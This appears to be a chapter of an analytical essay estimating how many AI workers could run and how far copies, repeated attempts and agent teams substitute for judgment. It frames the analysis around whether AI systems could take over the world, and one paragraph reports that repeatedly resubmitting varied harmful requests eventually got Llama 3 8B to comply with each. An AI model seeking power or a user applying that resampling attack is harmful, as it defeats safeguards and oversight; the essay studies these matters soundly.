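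Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objected that the amount of new cognitive labor is an empirical question that the usual case for AI risk does not address. She wrote that all AI systems together probably could not take over the world if they were only slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million present-day civilizations. Timing also matters, because if AI at first supplied only a tiny share of the world's cognitive labor and took decades to supply most of it, people would by then have long experience of dealing with AI systems that tried to grab power.

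Karnofsky does give a number, so in his case the objection is only that the number needs better evidence. Some of that evidence now exists, because researchers can base estimates on real chips and models. Grace also asked how much of the new labor would go toward the AI systems' own goals and how much toward the tasks people gave them, which can't be determined by counting instances.

### One company's digital workers

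In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy on tasks that its model GPT-5 could do. The calculation requires the number of tokens OpenAI produced in a day and the number equivalent to a day of human work.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. The first started from the chips OpenAI had for running models, which were equivalent to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Allowing for chips reaching only a fraction of their peak speed in practice, Epoch AI put their output at about $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which implies between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second method started from ChatGPT's usage, about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter as many tokens again for customers who connect their own software to the model,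 that makes 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to reach a median estimate of 19 trillion.

It also estimated the number of tokens in a human workday in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion daily tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, but this assumes that a GPT-5 token is equivalent to a token of human thought. The second uses completed work. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. A workday then corresponds to 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives OpenAI the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

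Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Much of that uncertainty is about how many tokens equal a human workday. Estimates run from 240,000 to 8 million, a factor of more than 30, while estimates of daily token output differ by a factor of about ten. Some earlier calculations divided a company's computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. On Epoch AI's figures, that method would give OpenAI only about 100,000 workers.

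Even 7 million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, and hundreds of times the roughly 10,000 people who worked at the leading AI companies. But those chips were already serving ChatGPT users, so OpenAI could have moved all of them to a project of its own only by shutting down its main business.

### How many agents the world's chips could run

Epoch AI's next estimate, from October 2026, covers the whole world and is based on the supply of the specialized fast memory that AI chips need, which limits how many chips manufacturers can make. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) converts projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 into a number of GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, and multiplies that by the number of agents each chip could run at once. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model like those behind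 today's coding tools.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run at the same time on frontier models, the most capable ones available. Multiplying by 4.2 gives the working hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model, matching the hours of 8 billion workers.

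The figures of 7 million and 700 million AI workers measure different things, so they don't show how much the AI workforce is growing over the two years between them. The earlier figure covers one company and converts tokens into completed work, while the later one covers every company's chips and compares only hours, which amounts to setting $q$ at 1. Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies, so $q$ could be higher or lower. Delays in building data centers could also keep some of the chips idle for a time, and developers will use others to train new models.

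It is unclear whether customers will pay for so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue has recently grown fivefold a year, but even at that pace it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. So prices will have to fall, demand will have to grow faster than it has, or much of the hardware will have to be used for something other than paid work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June, however, that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

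The supply is growing quickly too. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the agent-running capacity of all AI chips sold to date rose 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their capacity for raw arithmetic rose only 2.6-fold. Agent-running capacity grew faster because Li's index gives weight to the size and speed of a chip's memory, which newer chips have improved the most. Memory matters because an agent on a long task has to keep a record of everything it has read and done, which the index assumes is 262,000 tokens per session.

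*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the total capacity of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year, with a 90 percent range of 4.2 to 5.1. The index describes what the hardware should be able to do. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Replacing Nvidia's older H200 with the GB300 raises capacity per chip eightfold, but the next generation should raise it only about 2.2-fold.

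### Why the best workers may be scarce

All these counts are based on a fixed amount of computation per instance. But users can choose how much computation to give reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A speaker explained in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, that these models perform better the more their users spend on running them. The same chips can therefore run many instances with ordinary performance or a few with excellent performance.

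In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worked out what this could mean for Karnofsky's kind of estimate. He assumed that a top human expert costs $300 an hour and that the first AI to match one would cost ten times as much, or $3,000, for the same work. OpenAI was then spending about $5 billion a year on computing, or $570,000 an hour. If that tripled every year for three years, it would reach about $15 million an hour, enough to run 5,000 expert-level instances at once. Since software works about four times as many hours as a person, these would equal 20,000 human experts.

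The calculation is easy to redo with other figures:

$$W = \frac{\text{computing budget per hour}}{\text{price of an hour's worth of human work}} \times 4$$

At $3 per hour of work instead of $3,000, the same budget would pay for 20 million workers instead of 20,000. That price is realistic for some work. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 to do a software task that takes an engineer an hour. Whether the budget pays for thousands of workers or millions therefore depends on how much an hour of useful work costs at the required quality.

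Actual budgets are still below the one Greenblatt imagined. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.5 million an hour. If Anthropic spent all of it on running a model at Greenblatt's $3,000, it would have the equivalent of about 6,000 experts.

Greenblatt didn't expect the shortage to last. He compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o mini, which was roughly equivalent but cost about a hundredth as much and was trained about a year and a half later. That implies a 20-fold gain in efficiency per year, and AI that can do expert research would probably speed this up. If the gain were 50-fold a year, 20,000 workers would become a million after one year. He later added that the scarcity might last three months or less. When someone replied that so short a delay would hardly change the strategic outcome,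 Greenblatt disagreed, because by the time expert-level labor became plentiful, the same money would also buy a smaller amount of substantially superhuman labor.

His calculation weakens the case that more copies can make up for worse judgment, because at any given time the most plentiful copies are well below the best in ability. An agent that needs the best available judgment can therefore run far fewer copies than one that accepts weaker workers. An agent can also use computing capacity to make copies run faster. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario for the next few years of AI, one company runs about a million copies at the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

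| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Copies of a future human-level AI that could run for a year on the computing power used to train it | Several hundred million |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's daily output, converted into human workdays | 7 million (400,000 to about 300 million) |
| Li and Bye | Hours that frontier agents could run on chips shipped worldwide from 2025 through 2027 | 140 to 700 million full-time employees |
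| Greenblatt | First expert-level AI, at ten times human cost, on one company's projected budget | 20,000 |

### What the work costs

The price of AI labor is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $300 per thousand questions. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 40 cents per thousand.

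*Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, describes how researchers tracked the cost of AI performance on five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. For each level of performance, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each point in time, counting both the tokens it used and the price per token. Costs fell by about 47 percent a quarter on average, somewhat faster in mathematics and slower in games.

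The decline also slows as a given level of performance gets older. Costs drop by about 66 percent a quarter when a model first reaches a level, and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. Over a full year, the first rate would cut costs 75-fold and the second less than fivefold. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until rivals catch up.

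They also warn that developers may train models specifically for such tests, and that a good score isn't the same as useful work. Real customers save less, because they don't switch to the cheapest adequate model every time a new one appears. Many buy the best model available instead of settling for last year's quality, and may spend more than before because it can do more for them.

A low running cost also matters less when people have to check the results. Suppose an engineer who earns $75 an hour gives an agent a task that would take her an hour. Each attempt costs $5 and succeeds half the time, and she needs ten minutes to check it. She needs two attempts on average, which cost $10 to run and $25 in her time. The $35 total is less than half the cost of doing the task herself. If the running cost then falls 13-fold, the total falls only to about $26, because checking still takes $25 of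 her time. Cheaper AI would bring her closer to free labor only if its work also needed less checking, or if software could do the checking.

### How long an agent can work without failing

Software does not get tired, but it does make mistakes, and a long task offers more chances to make one. METR summarizes an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the agent completes half the time. The simplest way to extend that figure to other tasks is to assume that the chance of a fatal error is the same at every step. The chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

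$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon.

An agent with an eight-hour horizon completes a one-hour task 92 percent of the time and a 40-hour task only 3 percent of the time. To be 99 percent reliable, it would have to stick to tasks of about seven minutes. To complete a 40-hour task nine times out of ten, it would need a horizon of about 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. An employer who needs work to be right nearly every time can therefore safely delegate only tasks much shorter than the agent's horizon.

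A constant error rate is only a starting assumption. An agent that makes a serious error in 1 percent of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If it catches and repairs nine in ten of those errors, it has an even chance of completing nearly 700. But an early misunderstanding can make all the work that depends on it wrong, in which case the risk of failure grows as the work goes on.

Checks along the way help even more. Suppose someone can reliably check the work every two hours, and the agent repeats only the part that went wrong. The agent with the eight-hour horizon then needs about 48 hours on average to complete the 40-hour task. With a check only at the end, it would need an average of 32 full attempts, or 1,280 hours. An agent's ability to finish long tasks therefore depends on reliable intermediate checks.

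Keeping watch is different because one mistake needn't ruin the rest, and endurance can replace a forecast. An agent might check a market for bargains once a minute and overlook a real one in 10 percent of checks. If each bargain lasts at least three minutes and the misses are independent, the agent will miss at most one bargain in a thousand. Its miss rate won't rise at night. Covering all 168 hours of the week with people would take four of them, working some overtime.

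False alarms are the main problem in this case. If one check in a thousand wrongly reports a bargain, the agent will raise more than one false alarm a day, and acting on them could cost more than the real bargains bring in. The agent or its owner also has to judge which opportunities are worth taking.

### AI labor inside OpenAI and Epoch AI

A company that makes its own models can use more of their labor than almost anyone else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June 2026, agents in the company's research organization ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, the organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. That is about 25 hours of agent time, so on an average working day each researcher had the equivalent of one agent running around the clock.

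The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000 worth. Spending has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so the ratio of 3.1 is probably already out of date. This growth can't continue for long, because a year of it would multiply spending about 4,000 times.

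These figures measure running time and spending, not output. Three agent-workdays may produce more than three people would in a day, or much less. OpenAI reports that its researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments, but doubts that research as a whole is speeding up as much. The number of experiments also rose partly because the company had more computing power. Researchers asked fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions, so agents seem to have taken over some of the help that people used to give one another.

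OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also used AI to classify which of its researchers' requests had succeeded, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

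That finding weakens the correction for hours in the estimates above, which uses a factor of 4.2 on the assumption that agents work through nights and weekends. An agent that needs a person's help at midnight may wait until morning. If most long tasks need help at some point, the supply of labor depends partly on how many people are available to give it, and adding copies would make agents wait longer for help. OpenAI's figure also covers only successful tasks, and OpenAI does not say how many of them would have failed without help.

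OpenAI sorted the agents' research output by type and found increases in every category from January to August, especially in technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. People still decided what to work on and which results to pursue, so the company added a great deal of labor without relying on the models for long-range judgment.

Outside evidence suggests that the models fall short of a good employee. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its own work. Epoch AI reports that none met its standard for employees. Another of its tests, InnovationEval, examines whether frontier models can automate AI research and development, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, answers, in short, "not yet". OpenAI's claim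 is compatible with both results, because an intern who works under direction doesn't have to be able to do the whole job.

Copying achieves less when agents can do most of a job but not all of it. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck. If agents take over 80 percent of a job and finish their part instantly, the person who does the remaining 20 percent can get through five times as much work as before, however many copies the company runs.

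## Many attempts in place of picking the right one

An agent that can't tell which of 20 approaches to a problem will work can run an instance on each and keep whatever succeeds.

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a $p = 5$ percent chance of success, 20 independent attempts produce at least one success 64 percent of the time. A forecaster who chooses well enough to double $p$ to 10 percent needs about 10 attempts for the same result. While $p$ is small, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts depends almost entirely on $np$, so doubling the number of attempts helps about as much as doubling $p$ through better choices.

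The more often an agent succeeds, the more attempts an agent with half its skill needs to match it. Matching a single attempt that works 99 percent of the time takes seven attempts that each work 50 percent of the time. If an attempt has no chance of working ($p = 0$), repeating it doesn't help.

### The repeated-sampling experiments of 2024

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give many different answers to one question. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how many problems models could solve through repeated attempts. They gave two Llama 3 models 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in four collections: grade-school word problems, harder mathematics problems, formal proofs and programming contests. They also gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each problem in a fifth collection, SWE-bench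 Lite, which consists of real faults in published software. They counted a problem as covered if at least one attempt solved it.

Coverage rose in all five collections. DeepSeek's model fixed 15.9 percent of the software faults with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 percent with one attempt. Some very weak models improved even more. Pythia-160M solved 0.27 percent of the harder mathematics problems with one attempt and 57 percent with 10,000. But no Pythia model solved any of the programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

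Repeated attempts with a cheaper model could also save money. Five attempts per fault with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6 percent of the faults for $10.80. One attempt per fault with GPT-4o fixed 24 percent for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7 percent for $51. Which model did better for the same amount of computation depended on the task. Brown and colleagues found that the smaller Llama model covered more problems in three collections, but the larger one was almost always better at programming contests.

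### Why extra attempts bring less and less

The simple formula overestimates the progress from repeated attempts. If DeepSeek's model had had a 15.9 percent chance of fixing each fault on each attempt, five attempts would have fixed 58 percent of the faults and 250 would have fixed practically all. But 15.9 percent is an average over faults that the model fixes easily and faults that it almost never fixes, and repetition adds little for either kind.

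Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how such a mixture slows the average. They confirmed that the formula holds for each problem separately, so the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Across a whole collection it can fall much more slowly. Suppose the problems' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After $k$ attempts at each problem, the share still unsolved is

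$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

The failure rate across the collection is 10 percent after 9 attempts and 1 percent after 99, so each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many attempts. For a single problem with a 10 percent success rate, each tenfold reduction takes only 22 more attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that how fast the failure rate falls for a collection depends on how many of its problems have success rates close to zero.

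Shared blind spots have a similar effect on a single problem. Suppose that half the time every attempt fails because all the copies misread the question or lack the same idea, and that otherwise each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. The average chance is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is now only 44 percent, and more attempts can't raise it above 50 percent.

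In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026), going from 32 to 64 attempts with one theorem-proving model produced no new proofs, although every attempt used a different random seed. Giving the model varied outlines continued to produce new proofs. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that search for information. Agents working in parallel opened with nearly identical queries, retrieved overlapping evidence and failed together. Deliberately varying the opening queries raised scores by five to seven percentage points on questions that require several steps of research, with no extra computation. The benefit of more attempts therefore depends on how many different ideas the agent tries. Thinking of varied options takes some skill, though probably less than knowing in advance which of them will work.

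Knowing when to stop takes skill too. In the example with the blind spot, 20 failures in a row reduce the probability that the problem is solvable from 50 to 11 percent, and the next attempt has only a 1.1 percent chance of success. If success is worth 50 times the price of an attempt, the agent should give up after 14 failures, but if every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance, it should keep trying until it succeeds. An agent can't tell these cases apart without forecasting how often such problems are unsolvable.

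### Recognizing the attempt that worked

A correct answer among thousands is of little use to an agent that can't identify it. Brown and colleagues had no automatic check for mathematics problems posed in ordinary language. As attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of the harder problems for which the smaller Llama model produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. They tried to select one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly by any selection method was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. In *OPE* (2026), majority voting on a set of contest problems likewise stopped improving after about 20 attempts, while the chance that at least one answer was right kept rising.

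Programmers can check code by running tests, but tests sometimes pass a faulty program. Suppose a check accepts every correct result and also a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. An agent that keeps trying until something passes will end up with a correct result with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f},$$

whatever its budget. If $p$ is 5 percent and the check accepts one wrong result in ten, this comes to 34 percent. Doubling $p$ raises it to 53 percent, which no number of attempts at the lower skill can match.

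Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in practice. They had models write short programs, kept the ones that passed a standard set of tests, and ran those through a much larger hidden set. Weaker models' programs failed the hidden tests more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers assigned a penalty to each faulty program that passed the standard tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free, because wrong programs tended to pass on the problems that needed many attempts. When an undetected fault did more harm than a correct program did good, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

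Human experts can catch more errors, but their time is expensive. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a search through 700 open questions from a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which AI screened candidate solutions before experts evaluated them. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), only 6.5 percent of the 200 solutions that Google DeepMind graded were meaningfully correct, so the graders read about 15 solutions for each correct one.

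Mathematicians can avoid most of that reading by having the AI write its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended question. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) ran a simple proving system on 236 formal statements listed as open, and the system settled eight of them. It also disproved several others, but only because they were misstated, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked one of its assumptions.

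### When the copies vote

Where no good check exists, an agent can still ask many copies for a judgment and average the answers. This helps only to the extent that their errors cancel. If the errors are equally variable and the average correlation between two of them is $\rho$, then $n$ judgments are worth as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.2$, 100 copies count as about five, and a million copies still count as no more than five, because the limit is $1/\rho$.

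Recent measurements suggest that even different models share many of their mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The panel's vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

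*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used a proof checker, so it did not need votes, but most judgments about business or politics have no such checker. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured several panels of models on judging which of two answers is better.

| Panel | Average correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
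| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models were right more than 90 percent of the time, but they shared more of their remaining errors than the small models did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and also found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Replacing the models in a group with more accurate ones therefore doesn't necessarily improve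 the group's answers.

Copies of one model probably share at least as many errors as different models of similar ability. Hossain and colleagues compared two versions of a small model that differed only in the random seed used in training. The two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models in that comparison was 0.24.

Correlated errors do less damage when one success is enough and someone can recognize it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, which is the score the group would have reached with a perfect way to check answers. Some of those correct answers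 must have been lucky guesses, since each question offered only a few options.

### Price, ruin and rivals

An attempt is worth making only if its probability of success, $p$, times the value of success exceeds its price. An agent half as likely to succeed can therefore justify paying only half as much per attempt. This limit hardly matters when an attempt costs less than a cent, as it did for DeepSeek's model, but is important when each one requires a factory.

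Some failures also prevent further attempts. Suppose each failure has a probability $r$ of putting the agent out of action, because it goes bankrupt or someone shuts it down. The formula for imperfect checks, with $r$ in place of $f$, then gives the agent's chance of ever succeeding. At $p = 5$ percent and $r = 20$ percent, that chance is 21 percent, however many attempts the agent is willing to make. Doubling $p$ raises it to 36 percent.

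Rivals can learn from failures too. Suppose they respond to each one by reducing the next attempt's chance of success by a tenth. An agent that starts at 5 percent then has a 36 percent chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, compared with 64 percent if rivals don't learn. Even if it never stops trying, its chance is only 40 percent. An agent that starts at 10 percent has a 64 percent chance of eventually succeeding. A few well-chosen attempts may therefore beat many poor ones, because rivals learn from each failure.

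The data that Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed include attacks in which researchers repeatedly submitted variations of 159 harmful requests to AI models that were supposed to refuse them. One model, Llama 3 8B, complied with at least one variation of each request within the permitted number of attempts. The models did not change during the attacks, but a company that noticed thousands of similar requests could block the account or change the model.

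Writing software and proving theorems satisfy most of these conditions. A failed program or proof usually costs little, harms nobody if it stays on a test machine, and is hidden from competitors. By contrast, if it takes $100,000 and two years to find out whether a new business will work, 20 attempts cost $2 million, and making them all at once takes 20 sets of customers and suppliers. Early sales don't reliably show whether a company will succeed, copies of one model may propose similar products, and competitors can see which ones sell. Venture capital funds back many companies because they can't tell which will succeed, but they need a lot of money to start.

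Making many attempts helps most with the short-term, checkable tasks where Barak and Edelman already expected AI to excel. It helps much less with a ten-year strategy, because an agent can't try 20 versions to see which turns out best.

### Open conjectures in 2026

Making many attempts can work well in mathematics when the results are easy to check. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, all written in Lean. Claude Opus 4.8 made one attempt at each, with a limit of $50, and resolved 147, or 30 percent. Because the attempts were spread across all the conjectures, the agent did not have to predict which ones it could resolve.

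The successful attempts cost about $10 each on average. If every failed attempt used its full $50, the whole run cost nearly $19,000, or about $127 per conjecture resolved. Someone who knew in advance which 147 could be resolved would have spent only about $1,500. Trying them all cost about 13 times as much, but $127 is still cheap for a mathematical result. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention, though, and their importance is uncertain.

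Much of this success came from better models. AlphaProof Nexus, an earlier Google DeepMind system with an elaborate search procedure, had resolved 44 of the same conjectures (9 percent) at a similar cost per success. Aarhus University reports that it also solved 9 of 353 formalized Erdős problems. In Adamczewski's runs, spending ten times as much per conjecture raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage points. At that rate, going from 9 percent to 30 percent by spending alone would take about a hundred times the money. The comparison is rough, because the rate comes from the newer models and the systems also differ in design. The next generation of models raised the success rate by only a few points on a random sample of 100 conjectures.

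Ability mattered more on harder problems. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 Erdős conjectures for their difficulty and interest, and gave five models one attempt at each with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, while the other four models resolved none in a combined 272 attempts. These tests don't separate choosing a promising approach from carrying it out well, so the difference reflects general mathematical ability as well as judgment.

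Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. It resolved the original two conjectures in every attempt, six for one and four for the other. It resolved three others in some attempts but not all, and it failed in all 172 attempts on another 56. At this scale, repetition could therefore have helped only with the three it resolved some of the time. The whole effort cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the first run.

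An agent can also spend the budget for several attempts on one longer attempt. Moalla and colleagues compared the two approaches on five Erdős problems, using the same model throughout. One long attempt succeeded 82.5 percent of the time at an average cost of $138, counting failures, while sets of three separate attempts needed $202 to do at least as well. Unlike a fresh copy, a long attempt can build on what has already failed. With larger budgets, separate attempts reached higher success rates. On a sixth problem, which AlphaProof Nexus had solved, the proof checker ran out of time in all 16 attempts.

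Instructions also made a large difference. With a limit of $150 per attempt, a single attempt with detailed instructions outperformed six attempts with one-line instructions. Among other things, the detailed instructions told the model not to give up just because a problem was open.

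## Dividing one job among many agents

Separate attempts at a proof can run side by side because no attempt depends on another's result. But most large jobs have parts that depend on one another, so a thousand agents sharing such a job don't finish it a thousand times faster than one agent would.

### The limit from sequential work

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the most that extra workers can achieve. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of a job has to happen one step after another, and that $n$ equally fast agents can divide the rest evenly. Together they finish faster than a single agent by a factor of

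$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/n}.$$

If 10 percent of the work is strictly sequential, 100 agents finish 9.2 times as fast as one. A thousand agents finish 9.9 times as fast, and adding more can't raise the speedup above ten times.

Waiting has the same effect. If a project spends half its time waiting for deliveries, laboratory results or replies from customers, even infinitely fast thinking would only double its pace. Agents can work on something else in the meantime, so a company with a thousand unrelated projects can still keep a thousand agents busy. But agents working on other projects don't help a company finish one particular project before a rival does.

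The formula also assumes that coordination takes no time. Suppose instead that each additional agent adds 0.1 percent of the time one agent would need for the whole job, because the others have to keep track of what it is doing. As a share of the time one agent would need, the job then takes

$$s+\frac{1-s}{n}+0.001(n-1).$$

When 10 percent of the work is sequential, a group of 30 agents is fastest, finishing 6.3 times as fast as one agent. A group of 100 finishes only 4.8 times as fast as one, and a group of 900 takes exactly as long as one.

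Fred Brooks made a similar point about people in *The Mythical Man-Month*, where he warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when AI agents built web applications, the number of tokens each agent used fell as the group grew to about eight, and then rose. Token use doesn't show how soon the groups finished or how good their work was.

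### Diminishing returns in research

Economists often model research by counting $L$ researchers as $L^\lambda$, with $\lambda$ below 1, partly because two groups may make the same discovery and a larger field has to take on less promising projects. A thousand times as many researchers produce about 32 times as much research in a year if $\lambda$ is 0.5, and about 178 times as much if it is 0.75. Unlike Amdahl's law, this rule sets no ceiling on output, but each equal gain in output takes a larger increase in the number of researchers.

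There is no agreed estimate of $\lambda$. Growth models often assume a value between 0.5 and 1. The value is hard to estimate from historical data because funding and equipment usually grow along with the number of researchers. For copies of one AI model, $\lambda$ could be lower than for people if the copies tend to think of the same projects, or higher if they keep one another better informed.

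The value of $\lambda$ also determines how many extra researchers are needed to make up for poor judgment. Suppose a group chooses its projects so badly that it produces half as much as an equally large group that chooses well. To catch up, it needs 2.5 times as many researchers if $\lambda$ is 0.75, and four times as many if $\lambda$ is 0.5. For independent attempts at a problem with a reliable check, about twice as many attempts were enough.

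### Why copies might coordinate better than people

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that most people underestimate what AI workers could do together. He imagines systems that can do basically anything a person can, which would let a company copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, and put the copies on a thousand projects.

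Patel expects management to change even more. A human chief executive sees only summaries of what thousands of employees do. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace the middle managers, review every change to the company's software and handle its negotiations, all following one plan. A central model could then absorb what the copies learned. Patel thinks they would communicate by passing their internal representations directly to one another, with almost no misunderstanding. He also expects them to avoid what economists call the principal-agent problem, because they would have no private interests that conflict with the company's.

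If Patel is right, coordination would take much less time than in the example above and fewer researchers would duplicate one another's work, but the sequential part of each job would remain. He gives his essay a 25 percent chance of roughly describing how such firms will work. He adds that even a perfectly coordinated firm needs an outside measure of success, such as profit and loss, because its internal plans can drift from what customers want.

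In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind list large collectives of agents as one of four ways AI might progress from human-level ability to doing more than a large human organization can. They consider it an open research question whether obstacles will slow this progress a little or a lot.

### Groups and single agents on the same tasks

Today's agents mostly communicate in text, as people do. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with small groups that had the same tools, instructions and total computation budget. In some groups, a managing agent called an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In others, the agents debated as equals, and some groups combined the two arrangements. In the simplest groups, the agents had no contact with each other, and a program combined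 their outputs. The experiments used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

| Success rate | One agent | Best type of group | Worst type of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

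Results were mixed on a sixth set of tasks, which agents carried out by typing commands into a computer. Averaged over everything, the groups did 0.3 percent worse than single agents.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent read news and regulations, another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Making an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because it takes a few steps in a fixed order. The groups assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which takes a moment, and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see. They used much of their budget on messages about a job that one agent could have finished in three steps. Dividing a job well requires judging in advance which parts will depend on one another, so using many agents takes a little foresight.

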